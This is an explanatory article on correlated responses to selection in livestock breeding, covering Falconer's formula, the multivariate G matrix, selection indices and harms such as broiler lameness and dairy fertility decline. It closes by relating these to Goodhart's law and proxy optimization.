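# Correlated response to selection as an analogy for proxy optimization

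## How selecting on one trait changes another

A correlated response to selection is a change in one trait across generations caused by selection on another. A dairy breeder who picks parents only for milk yield gets daughters that give more milk but tend to be less fertile, even if the breeder never recorded fertility. *Genetic Correlations and Antagonisms*, Rolf's guide for cattle producers, lists a high positive genetic correlation between milk yield and calving interval, the time from one calf to the next. This means that cows with genes for more milk tend to take longer to calve again.

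Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree and usually depend on many genes, predicts the size and direction of such side effects. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use selective breeding as an analogy for what can go wrong in training, but they seldom cite its equations. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal they care about, such as milk yield when a breeder wants a good cow. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the goal once someone optimizes it. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measured error.

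### Breeding values and shared genes

An animal's phenotype, which is what a farmer measures, has both inherited and environmental causes. A cow may produce a lot of milk because of her genes or because she had good feed and no infections, but she passes only her genes to her calves. An animal's breeding value is the part of its genetic merit for a trait that it passes on, on average, to its offspring. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) builds the theory of selection on breeding values. In this theory, the offspring's expected deviation from the population mean equals the average breeding value of their parents.

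Heritability, written h², is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning differences in breeding value. The same trait can have different heritabilities in different populations or environments. If every farm fed its cows identically, the environmental variance in milk yield would shrink and its heritability would rise, even with no change in the cows' genes.

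The genetic correlation, r_A, is the correlation between animals' breeding values for two traits, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The phenotypic correlation, r_P, is the correlation between the measured traits, and it reflects both genetic and environmental causes. Rolf calls genetic correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 low, and those above 0.6 or below −0.6 high. A table from Macmillan, drawn from a standard 1996 textbook, gives genetic correlations of −0.38 between milk yield and butterfat percentage in cattle and −0.17 between body weight and egg production in chickens.

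Genetic correlations have two main causes. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects both traits. Rolf's example is the cattle gene DGAT1, one variant of which raises milk fat and lowers milk yield. The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of different genes occur together more often than expected by chance, typically because the genes sit close together on a chromosome and calves inherit them as a block. The cause affects how easily a breeder can change one trait without the other. Chromosomes exchange segments every generation, which gradually breaks up blocks of linked genes, faster where the genes lie further apart, but this exchange cannot separate two effects of the same gene.

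Pleiotropy still allows some independent change, because two traits rarely share all their genes. Falconer (1960), in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, divided the genes behind any pair of traits into those that affect only the first, only the second, or both. Selection on one trait changes the frequencies of every gene that influences it, and the shared genes then change the other trait too. Some shared genes may increase both traits while others increase one and decrease the other, and r_A measures only the net effect. A genetic correlation near zero can therefore mean that two traits share no genes, or that they share many whose effects cancel.

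### From Darwin's "correlation of growth" to Falconer's textbook

Breeders knew that selecting on one trait changes others long before anyone could explain why. Charles Darwin called this "correlation of growth". In *On the Origin of Species*, reproduced at Darwin Online, he wrote that "the whole organisation is so tied together" during development that accumulated changes in one part modify others. For example, he noted that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and pigeons with long beaks have large ones. In the 1859 edition, also at Darwin Online, he concluded that a person who goes on selecting any peculiarity will almost certainly "unconsciously modify other parts of the structure". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the idea also let him account for changes that gave an organism no apparent advantage, since a useful change elsewhere could have caused them.

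Darwin had no working theory of inheritance and called the laws behind the correlation mysterious. The statistician R. A. Fisher supplied the foundation in 1918 by showing how to estimate genetic variance from the resemblance between relatives. Douglas Falconer, a geneticist in Edinburgh, brought the subject to a wide readership in 1960 with *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics*. According to *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*, the book used simpler notation and more intuitive derivations than Fisher's. Breeders still use Falconer's formula for correlated response from that book.

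### The direct and the correlated response

Suppose a breeder measures one trait and keeps only the animals above some threshold as parents. The response of that trait in the next generation is

R = h²S = i·h²·σ_P

R is the offspring's mean minus the mean of the whole parental generation before selection. S, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' mean minus that same generation mean. The selection intensity, i, is S divided by σ_P, the trait's phenotypic standard deviation. Keeping the best 40 percent of animals gives an i of about 1.0, and keeping the best 20 percent gives about 1.4. The offspring usually keep only part of their parents' advantage, because some of it came from favorable chance effects of the environment.

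Now let the breeder select on trait X and ask what happens to trait Y. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives the answer in three steps. The direct response in X is i·h_X·σ_AX, where h_X is the square root of the heritability of X and σ_AX is the standard deviation of its breeding values. For each unit by which breeding values for X rise, breeding values for Y change on average by r_A·σ_AY/σ_AX, the slope of a regression of one on the other. Multiplying the two gives i·h_X·r_A·σ_AY. Since σ_AY equals h_Y·σ_PY, the result is Falconer's formula:

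CR_Y = i·h_X·h_Y·r_A·σ_PY

The correlated response of trait Y to selection on trait X is CR_Y = i·h_X·h_Y·r_A·σ_PY, where i is the intensity of selection on X, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_A is the genetic correlation and σ_PY is the phenotypic standard deviation of Y. The equation does not include the phenotypic correlation. The product h_X·h_Y·r_A, which geneticists often call the co-heritability, takes the place of h² in the equation for the direct response.

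Breeders also use correlated responses deliberately. If a trait is expensive to measure, or shows in only one sex, they can select on a genetically correlated trait that is easier to measure. Selecting on this proxy, Y, improves the target trait, X, more than selecting on X directly when i_Y·r_A·h_Y exceeds i_X·h_X. This happens when the genetic correlation is high and Y is either much more heritable than X or can be selected much more intensely.

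Falconer tested these predictions on mice by treating growth on a normal diet and growth on a diet diluted with ground oat husks as two traits. He selected some lines on the normal diet and others on the diluted one, and in every generation he reared second litters on the opposite diet to measure the correlated response. Selection on each diet gave a separate estimate of the genetic correlation between the two traits, and under the theory the two estimates should agree. They did over the first four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65. From the fourth generation to the thirteenth, they were 1.25 and −0.02, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Falconer had no replicate lines and had an unselected control at only one generation, so the exact later values deserve little weight. He attributed the discrepancy to changes that selection had caused in the genetic parameters.

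Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, used a computer model to show how selection can change the genetic correlation between two traits. Selection quickly drives the gene variants with large effects on the chosen trait towards fixation, the point at which every animal carries the same variant. A fixed gene no longer contributes to the covariance between the traits, so the correlation changes in a way that depends on which trait the breeder selects. In one of their cases, nine generations of selection on one trait implied a genetic correlation of about −0.25, while selection on the other trait, from the same starting population, implied +0.25. Falconer's formula therefore forecasts only a few generations ahead, and a breeder who relies on it for longer has to keep re-estimating the genetic correlation, r_A.

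### Several traits at once

Natural selection, and most real breeding, acts on many traits together. Then a new difficulty appears, because the parents' average for a trait can change for two reasons: selection favoured that trait, or selection favoured something correlated with it. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows how to get from the one-trait equation to one that handles both. Heritability is the additive genetic variance V_A divided by the phenotypic variance V_P, so R = h²S is the same as R = V_A·(S/V_P). With several traits, tables of variances and covariances replace the single variances, and matrix inversion replaces division:

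Δz = Gβ, with β = P⁻¹S

Δz lists the changes in the trait means from one generation to the next. The G matrix is the table of additive genetic variances and covariances among the traits, and P is the matching table for the traits as measured. S now lists a selection differential for every trait. β, the selection gradient, measures direct selection on each trait with the other measured traits held fixed. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) credit the equation to a 1979 paper by Russell Lande, who adapted the statistical tools of plant and animal breeders. In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed field biologists how to estimate β by multiple regression of fitness on the traits. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, regards separating selection from inheritance as central to their approach. P⁻¹S describes selection within a generation, which changes the mix of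 animals whether or not the traits are heritable. G then determines how much of the change reaches the offspring.

For two traits the equation written out is

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₂₂β₂ + G₁₂β₁

The first term in each line is the response to direct selection on that trait. The second is the response caused by selection on the other trait, through the genetic covariance G₁₂.

LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* works through a well-known case in Darwin's finches. Researchers measured 634 medium ground finches in 1976, and only 15 percent survived into 1977. The survivors were heavier than average and had longer, deeper bills. Selection favoured heavy birds with deep bills, but among birds of the same weight and bill depth it slightly favoured short bills. Bill length therefore had a negative selection gradient (−0.144), even though its selection differential was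 positive (+0.54). Mean bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 in the next generation, because its genetic correlations with weight and bill depth were 0.95 and 0.90.

β separates direct from indirect selection only among the measured traits, a limit that matters for any analogy with proxies. If the researchers had left out bill depth, part of the selection on it would have shown up in the gradients for weight and bill length.

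Genetic covariance can also block a response altogether. Walsh gives a case with genetic variances of 10 and 40 and a covariance of 20, so the genetic correlation is exactly 1. Without the covariance, selection with gradients of 2 on the first trait and −1 on the second would raise the first by 20 and lower the second by 40. The actual response is zero for both, because no animal in that population has the genes to be high in one trait and low in the other.

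### A worked example with milk and fertility

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real herd. Phenotypic standard deviations serve as the units, so σ_P is 1 for both traits. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.36 and fertility one of 0.04, which makes h 0.6 for milk and 0.2 for fertility. The genetic correlation is −0.4. The breeder selects on milk alone with an intensity of 1.4. (Bulls give no milk, and breeders rank them on their relatives' records; the example ignores this and treats every parent as having a record of its own.)

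The direct response in milk is 1.4 × 0.36 = 0.504. The correlated response in fertility is 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.067. In one generation, milk rises by about half a standard deviation and fertility falls by about a fifteenth of one. The fall looks small mainly because so little of the variation in fertility is heritable. In standard deviations of breeding value, milk gains 0.84 and fertility loses 0.34. The loss is 0.4 times the gain because the genetic correlation is −0.4.

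The matrix form gives the same answer. In these units the diagonal entries of G are the two heritabilities, 0.36 and 0.04, and the off-diagonal entry G₁₂ is the co-heritability, 0.6 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.048. The breeder selects directly only on milk, so β = (1.4, 0). The change in milk is 0.36 × 1.4 = 0.504 and the change in fertility is −0.048 × 1.4 = −0.067.

Now add the environment. Cows that get better feed and care may both milk more and conceive more easily, so let the environmental correlation r_E, the correlation between the non-inherited influences on the two traits, be +0.3. Walsh gives the formula that combines the two sources:

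r_P = r_A·h_X·h_Y + r_E·√((1 − h_X²)(1 − h_Y²))

The genetic part of the phenotypic correlation is −0.048, and the environmental part is 0.3 × √(0.64 × 0.96), or about 0.235. Their sum is about +0.19, so in the herd's records high-yielding cows tend to be more fertile. Low heritability in either trait is enough for the environmental part to outweigh the genetic part.

| | Milk yield | Fertility |
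|---|---|---|
| Selected parents compared with the herd (S) | +1.40 | +0.26 |
| Direct selection (β) | 1.40 | 0 |
| Forecast from each trait alone (h²S) | +0.504 | +0.010 |
| Actual response (Gβ) | +0.504 | −0.067 |

The parents the breeder picks are 0.26 standard deviations more fertile than the herd average, but their daughters are less fertile than that average, by exactly as much as before, because r_E does not enter Falconer's formula. Applying the one-trait equation to fertility would wrongly predict a slight improvement. The matrix form gives the correct result. The +0.26 is entirely a by-product of selection on milk, so multiplying S by P⁻¹ removes it and leaves a gradient of zero on fertility.

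Phenotypic and genetic correlations often have the same sign and roughly the same magnitude, as Walsh notes, so this reversal is not typical, but it does occur in real populations. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports a genetic correlation of −0.63 between body weight and another body measurement, labelled CF, but an environmental correlation of +0.16 and a phenotypic correlation of +0.05. Selection for heavier shrimp is predicted to reduce CF.

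The dairy breeder has to compare relatives to find the hidden correlation. If a mother and daughter do not share an environment, the covariance between the mother's milk yield and the daughter's fertility is half the genetic covariance, or −0.024 in the example. The breeder would need around 7,000 mother-daughter pairs to get an estimate two standard errors from zero, while the records of a few hundred cows would be enough to detect the misleading +0.19.

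## What selection for growth and milk did to cattle and chickens

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, have changed far more under selection than cattle have, partly because they breed faster. According to the University of Alberta, a hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock closer to 1,000, while a cow may have only one calf. Chicken breeders can therefore keep a much smaller fraction of each generation as parents, and the next generation arrives sooner.

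### Old and new strains on the same feed

Researchers cannot tell from farm records alone how much of a modern broiler's weight is due to its genes, because feed, housing and medicine improved over the same decades. They also need living birds with the old genes, which a few institutions have kept by maintaining control strains (flocks bred without selection).

The University of Alberta team raised two control strains, unselected since 1957 and 1978 respectively, alongside Ross 308, a commercial strain from 2005. Each strain had 180 chicks in four pens, and all ate the same modern feed. At 56 days, the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds weighed an average of 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams respectively. Over the first 42 days, the 2005 birds ate 1.67 grams of feed for each gram they gained, compared with 2.88 grams for the 1957 strain, although the older strain also spilled more feed.

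Since the strains shared their feed, housing and age, the differences in average weight come from their genes. The size of those differences still depends on the environment. A rich modern feed may bring out differences that a poorer one would hide, so a better experiment raises each strain on both old and new feed. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* did this and reported the following average weights at 42 days:

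| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

In *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003), better feed added 39 grams to the old strain and 546 grams to the new one. The new strain outweighed the old by 1,587 grams on the old feed and 2,094 grams on the new. The average of these two gaps attributes about 86 percent of the total difference of 2,133 grams to genes, but the genetic share depends on the diet because the modern birds benefit much more from good feed.

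Havenstein (1994), in *Growth, Livability, and Feed Conversion of 1957 vs 1991 Broilers*, used the same design with a 1991 strain and also examined the birds' legs for tibial dyschondroplasia, a defect in which cartilage in the shin bone fails to turn into bone. About 1.2 percent of the 1957 birds had it on either feed. In the 1991 strain, 25.6 percent had it on the 1957 feed and 48.6 percent on the modern feed. The modern genes raised the rate about twentyfold on the 1957 feed, and the modern feed nearly doubled it again, but only in the modern birds.

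By 42 days, 9.1 percent of the 1991 strain had died, compared with 3.3 percent of the 1957 strain. Most of the deaths in the 1991 strain came after the third week, from sudden collapse and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly that often accompanies heart failure. In the 2003 experiment, mortality was low in both strains but still about twice as high in the modern one.

### Lameness, heart failure and hungry parents

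*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) measured how well birds walked on ordinary British farms. Vets visited 176 flocks and scored about 51,000 birds from 0, a normal gait, to 5, unable to stand. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 percent scored 3 or worse, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Experiments with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or worse can be in pain. These figures are probably a little low, because the companies took part voluntarily and farmers had already culled some lame birds.

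Most of the birds came from one of two breeding companies. According to the survey's statistical model, switching a flock entirely from one company's birds to the other's would improve its average walking score by 0.24 points, about as much as reducing stocking density by 18.5 kilograms per square metre. Flocks also walked better when they had longer nights, whole wheat in their diet or crumbly feed pellets. Knowles and colleagues think these conditions helped mainly by slowing the birds' growth.

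Good husbandry can prevent most lameness even in a fast-growing strain. On the higher-welfare farms in *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, only about 1 percent of Ross 308 birds were lame in their last week, the same as in the slower-growing breed. The slower-growing birds still did better on other measures of leg health and had fewer deaths.

The evidence on heart disease is more mixed. More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart must pump more blood through the lungs. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* explains that in susceptible birds the lungs' blood vessels cannot carry the extra flow, which overloads the right side of the heart. According to the review, fast growth does not make this inevitable.

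*Mortality risk on farm and during transport* (Forseth, Moe and colleagues, 2023) used records from a Norwegian company that was replacing Ross 308 with a slower-growing hybrid, and estimated that the risk of death after the first week was about twice as high in Ross 308. In Denmark, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in mortality between Ross 308 and another slower-growing strain, at around 2 percent in both. However, about 34 percent of the dead Ross 308 birds had enlarged hearts, compared with 20 percent of the dead slower-growing birds. These percentages cover only birds that died, so they don't measure the risk to a living bird. The Danish farmers also kept the slower-growing strain a week longer, which allowed more time for deaths.

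The harm to reproduction appears in the broilers' parents, which have much the same genes for growth and appetite but must live long enough to breed. If they eat freely, they become obese. *Identification of novel candidate genes for follicle selection* describes hens that release several yolks at once, lose some inside the body and lay eggs with double yolks or defective shells. Breeders prevent this by limiting the birds' feed. In *Leptin receptor in the chicken ovary*, restricted hens ate 37 percent as much as freely fed ones until they began to lay, while *Identification of key genes and molecular mechanisms associated with low egg production* gives 50 to 60 percent as the usual practice. Restricted hens lay better but are hungry for much of their lives. The European Food Safety Authority notes in *Welfare of broilers on farm* that the restriction is most severe in the fastest-growing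 hybrids.

### Which harms come from shared genes

A comparison of strains measures all their genetic differences together. Some may be correlated responses to selection for growth, but others may come from selection on other traits, inbreeding or chance. Showing a genetic correlation requires data on relatives within one population, and such data exist for walking ability. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, cite heritabilities of 0.14 to 0.24 for gait score and moderate, unfavourable genetic correlations with both body weight and breast muscle. Selection for meat should therefore make gait worse unless breeders also select on gait.

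A second, weaker argument comes from the history of broiler breeding. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list problems that accompanied selection for growth, including poor survival of males, more disease and poor hatching, and note that all the breeding companies had similar problems at the same time. Chance and inbreeding would more likely have harmed each company's flocks differently. But the companies also had similar farming methods and may have had related stock, which could explain the similarity.

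Sometimes a single gene affects both the trait breeders want and other traits. In double-muscled beef cattle, a mutation that disables the myostatin gene increases muscle. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) reports that the mutation also lowers fertility, makes calving more difficult and reduces the calves' chance of survival.

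Inbreeding is a separate source of harm. Artificial insemination allows one bull to father thousands of calves, and any harmful recessive gene he carries spreads with them. Van Marle-Köster and Visser attribute several inherited defects in dairy cattle to the overuse of a few bulls, including one that disables white blood cells, and say that inbreeding has also lowered fertility generally. Much of this would have happened even if breeders had chosen the same few bulls for their coat colour. Using more bulls can reduce the harm from inbreeding, but it would not change a genetic correlation between milk and fertility.

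### Milk, fertility and heat

Dairy breeders long selected mainly for yields of milk, fat and protein. Van Marle-Köster and Visser say that livestock fertility has declined most in dairy cattle, which they attribute to unfavourable genetic correlations and inbreeding. Misztal and Lourenco put the genetic correlation between milk production and heat tolerance at about −0.4, so as cows are bred for yield, they cope less well with hot weather. Cows also suffer from mastitis, an infection of the udder, and from lameness, which is painful and can impair reproduction.

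*SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* (Ghiasi and Ghavi Hossein-Zadeh, 2026) used a simulation based on published gene studies and sorted 1,427 DNA variants by the direction of their effects on milk and fertility. For 578 of them, the version that helped one trait harmed the other. For another 460, one version helped both, so the two traits are not opposed at every gene. The simulation is a poor guide to how real herds respond, because it drew the sizes of the effects at random. Its starting population also had a slightly positive correlation between milk and fertility, so selection on milk alone improved both.

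A herd's fertility records can hide a genetic decline, because farmers adapt. Misztal and Lourenco describe dairy farmers installing better sprinklers and fans, inseminating cows on a fixed schedule when heat was hard to detect, and using sexed semen to get enough replacement heifers. Such measures raise the number of pregnancies without changing the genes calves inherit. Geneticists therefore separate the trend in daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of how readily a bull's daughters conceive, into genetic and management effects.

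In their classic 1998 review, *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw and colleagues collected more than 100 references on metabolic, reproductive and health problems in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle. They suggested that breeders could prevent further harm by selecting for other traits as well as production.

### The selection index and what it costs

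Breeders had a method for doing this long before Rauw's review. A selection index is a weighted score over several traits by which breeders rank animals, and in 1943 Lanoy Hazel showed how to choose the weights. The breeder first decides what a unit of genetic improvement in each trait is worth, and lists those values as a. The best weights to put on the animals' records, b, are then

b = P⁻¹Ga

where P and G are the phenotypic and genetic tables from the previous section. The formula takes account of how heritable each trait is, and it uses the record of one trait as evidence about others that share its genes.

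Take the illustrative herd again, in which selection on milk alone raised milk by 0.504 and lowered fertility by 0.067. Suppose the breeder now ranks cows on their milk record plus 1.2 times their fertility record. Selection through milk changes fertility in proportion to −0.048, and selection through fertility changes it in proportion to 1.2 × 0.04 = +0.048, so fertility stays where it is. The index has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.2² + 2 × 1.2 × 0.187), or about 1.70. The gain in milk is therefore

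1.4 × (0.36 − 1.2 × 0.048) / 1.70 ≈ 0.25

At the same selection intensity, protecting fertility has cost the breeder half the gain in milk.

Most of that loss comes from poor information. Only 4 percent of the variation in fertility records is genetic, so the breeder often rejects a good milker because of a failed pregnancy that had nothing to do with her genes. If the breeder knew every animal's breeding values exactly, the same weights would hold fertility constant, and the loss would be only 8 percent.

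| What the breeder ranks animals on | Change in milk | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk record | +0.504 | −0.067 |
| Milk record + 1.2 × fertility record | +0.249 | 0 |
| Exact breeding value for milk | +0.840 | −0.112 |
| Exact breeding values, milk + 1.2 × fertility | +0.770 | 0 |

Real breeders fall between these cases. They cannot know a bull's breeding value for fertility exactly, but averaging the records of many daughters removes much of the luck from their estimate.

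A trait can also keep declining under a selection index. In this example, Hazel's formula gives the weights 1 and 1.2 only if the breeder values a standard deviation of fertility almost five times as much as a standard deviation of milk. If the breeder values fertility any less than that, it keeps falling under the most profitable index.

Norway added fertility to its dairy breeding index in 1972, according to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, using the share of heifers that did not need a second insemination within 56 days. The main US index, Net Merit, added longevity in 1994 and daughter pregnancy rate in 2003. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, say that including such secondary traits stopped them from deteriorating. Misztal (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, adds that the trend farmers observed afterwards combined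 a continued downward pull from selection for production, an upward push from the index, and steady improvements in management. Fertility in the herd can therefore stay stable even if its genetic correlation with production is as unfavourable as before.

Broiler breeders have also had some success in improving leg health. Lisiecka and colleagues cite a study of commercial purebred lines in which several measures improved substantially over 25 years of selection, even though some had unfavourable genetic correlations with body weight.

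### Traits that breeders do not record

Breeders can select only for traits that someone has measured in the animals or their relatives. Misztal and Lourenco put the ratio of fertility records to performance records at about 1:1 in cattle, 1:15 in pigs and 1:200 in laying hens. A litter of fifteen piglets can yield fifteen growth records but only one record of the sow's reproduction. In their example of a population with 1,000 sows per generation, growth improved by 0.65 phenotypic standard deviations per generation, while the number of piglets born dead improved by only 0.02. They expect more trouble in pigs and chickens than in dairy cattle because fertility records are relatively scarce in those species.

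Genomic selection, which predicts breeding values from an animal's DNA, makes the imbalance more important. Breeders can choose parents at a younger age, so generations pass more quickly. The predictions are accurate for traits with many records but poor for traits with few records and low heritability. Misztal argues that widely recorded fitness traits can improve under this system while unrecorded ones decline faster than before, and that management does not speed up to match. Rauw and colleagues warned in 1998 that DNA techniques might raise production even faster, with more dramatic side effects.

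So far the evidence that this is happening is mostly informal. Misztal and Lourenco mention industry reports of poorer sow survival, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, and short teats and more calf deaths in dairy herds. They leave open whether the cause is pleiotropy or the spread of recessive genes. Early deaths are especially easy to miss, because farms may never take a DNA sample from an animal that dies young. The Groen Kennisnet textbook *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024) says that breeders usually notice negative correlated responses only afterwards, since it takes time to tell a lasting trend from a run of bad luck. When a trait is too hard to record, Misztal and Lourenco recommend selecting on a general trait, such as survival or length of productive life, which many defects would reduce.

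### Muir's hens

Some harms depend on which animals live together. Caged hens may peck one another to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to prevent it. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, with White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen, in cages that held several birds. Muir housed hens with the same father together and then kept or rejected each family as a group.

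Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, with most of the drop by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, partly because the hens lived longer. The surviving hens also laid more often, averaging 68 eggs a day per 100 hens instead of 52. Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens singly, and 9.1 percent of them died. The selected hens therefore survived about as well in groups as unselected hens did alone. Because Muir kept no unselected hens in group cages, better conditions may account for some of the fall in mortality.

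Selecting individual hens on their own egg records can favour a bird that lays well by driving its cage-mates from the feed or injuring them. When a family is caged together, its record includes the victims' losses, so a family of aggressive hens scores badly. In an ordinary correlated response, an animal's genes affect two of its own traits, but in Muir's cages a hen's survival depended partly on the genes of its cage-mates. Breeders could not detect this even from complete records of every bird unless the records also showed which birds had shared a cage.

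## Where breeding theory matches proxy optimization and where it differs

In the analogy with proxy optimization, the trait a breeder selects on is the proxy, and an animal's overall genetic merit is the goal. Merit is the sum of the animal's breeding values for different traits, each weighted by the trait's economic value, and Hazel's selection index is designed to estimate it. A dairy breeder who ranks cows on milk alone uses only one term of that sum.

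### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects by what breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. It is aimed at regulation, public policy and AI and does not discuss livestock, but most of its categories also apply to breeding.

In a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the highest scores selects some good candidates and some lucky ones, so the goal improves by less than the proxy suggests. R = h²S describes the same effect, with a milk record as the proxy and the breeding value as the goal. The shortfall is unavoidable, but the daughters of the selected animals are still better than the herd, and within one generation stricter selection always gives a larger gain.

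Stricter selection can slow adaptation over many generations. In *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which only the individuals with the best phenotypes reproduce, and each phenotype is a genetic value plus noise. Allowing fewer parents sped up adaptation to a point and then slowed it, because the few individuals selected were mostly those with favorable noise, and the population lost its best genotypes. Talyigás and colleagues call this a biological instance of Goodhart's law. In their main model each offspring has a single parent, so the turning point is a poor guide to the one for cattle, which mix the genes of two parents in every generation.

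Extremal effects occur when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, describe an example in Holstein cows. When cows gave less milk, fat cows were those that turned feed into fat instead of milk, and thinness was genetically correlated with a longer productive life. As yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through mid-lactation, and the correlation turned negative. A breeder who had selected for thin cows throughout would have lengthened their productive lives at first and shortened them later.

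Causal effects arise when the person using the proxy intervenes in the system and thereby changes how proxy and goal are related. For example, a farmer who inseminates cows on a fixed schedule makes pregnancy records a worse guide to genetic fertility. In the worked example, the herd records were misleading because good feed made high-yielding cows appear fertile, while their daughters became less so. The breeder only selected, and Manheim and Garrabrant class a mistake about causes under pure selection as regressional or extremal rather than causal. The example fits those categories only loosely, because the chosen cows' advantage in fertility is real and disappears only in the next generation, and Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has no step for inheritance.

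An adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. Ordinary breeding has no clear counterpart, because the animals do not know what the breeder is measuring. The closest case is Muir's hens, which could raise their own egg counts at their cage-mates' expense but were not responding to the breeder's measure. People can respond to the measure, and a farmer who sells bulls has a reason to make the bulls' records look good.

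John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a proxy can fail without anyone intending it. They use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal. They expect pressure towards it when something rewards or selects agents on the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that partly bypass the goal. The agents can be entirely passive. Breeding meets both conditions, since milk shares only some of its genes with the other traits that make up merit. John and colleagues also expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but say this still needs rigorous testing. They give no way to calculate when a proxy will fail or by how much, and the equations of quantitative genetics are more useful for that.

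### Why a fixed G matrix rules out a reversal

In the usual picture of Goodhart's law, optimizing the proxy improves the goal for a while and then starts to damage it. The equation Δz = Gβ cannot produce this pattern while G and β stay the same. Each trait then changes by a constant amount per generation, and so does merit, because it is a weighted sum of the traits.

In the illustrative herd, each generation of selection on milk raises milk by 0.504 standard deviations and lowers fertility by 0.067. Merit rises in every generation if a standard deviation of fertility is worth less than 7.5 times a standard deviation of milk, and falls in every generation if it is worth more. Selecting on a proxy therefore keeps improving the goal if the genetic correlation between them is positive, and harms it from the first generation if the correlation is negative.

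Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar result for a single round of selection. Their proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy, both follow bell-shaped normal distributions, and the two may be correlated. They then look only at candidates whose proxy exceeds a threshold m, and let m rise. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal among these candidates grows without limit, approximately as

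m · (V_goal + C) / (V_goal + V_disc + 2C)

where V_goal and V_disc are the two variances and C is the covariance between goal and discrepancy. Meanwhile, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart. The proxy becomes useless for ranking the very best candidates against each other, but raising the threshold still improves the goal.

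The fraction in this formula is closely related to heritability, h². It equals h² when the goal is the breeding value and the discrepancy is an independent environmental effect, because C is then zero. If C is negative and larger in magnitude than V_goal, the fraction is negative and selection lowers the goal from the start. This is possible only when the discrepancy varies more than the goal.

The result also depends on the shape of the distributions. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve), and the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is lowest. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls to its minimum. Traits that depend on many genes of small effect usually follow something close to a bell curve, so one generation of breeding is normally closer to the benign case.

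Majka and El-Mhamdi pick ever more extreme members of one fixed distribution, whereas breeders, over many generations, produce animals unlike any in the original population. The 2005 broilers in the Alberta experiment averaged more than four times the weight of the 1957 strain. Forecasting that far ahead means assuming that the relationships measured in the old flock still hold in the new one.

A reversal can happen only if the goal depends nonlinearly on the traits or G changes. For example, suppose merit is the gain in milk minus 10 times the square of the loss in fertility. The loss is squared because a small one means a few repeat inseminations, while a large one leaves too few calves to replace the herd. With the same G and the same selection as before, merit rises for six generations, then declines, and is below its starting level by the twelfth.

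### Genetic correlations that change

G changes, sometimes quickly. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, analysed records from one commercial line between 2009 and 2018, during which the company began selecting on DNA-based predictions. They estimated heritabilities and genetic correlations for overlapping periods of about three years. The heritability of growth fell from 35.1 to 16.5 percent, and the genetic correlation between growth and prolificacy, a trait related to litter size, went from −0.31 to −0.58. Misztal and Gowane summarize this as a halved heritability and a correlation 50 percent more antagonistic, which if anything understates the change. The four correlations between two growth traits and two fitness traits became 56 to 87 percent more negative. A third fitness trait, related to litter survival,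 kept roughly the same correlation with growth.

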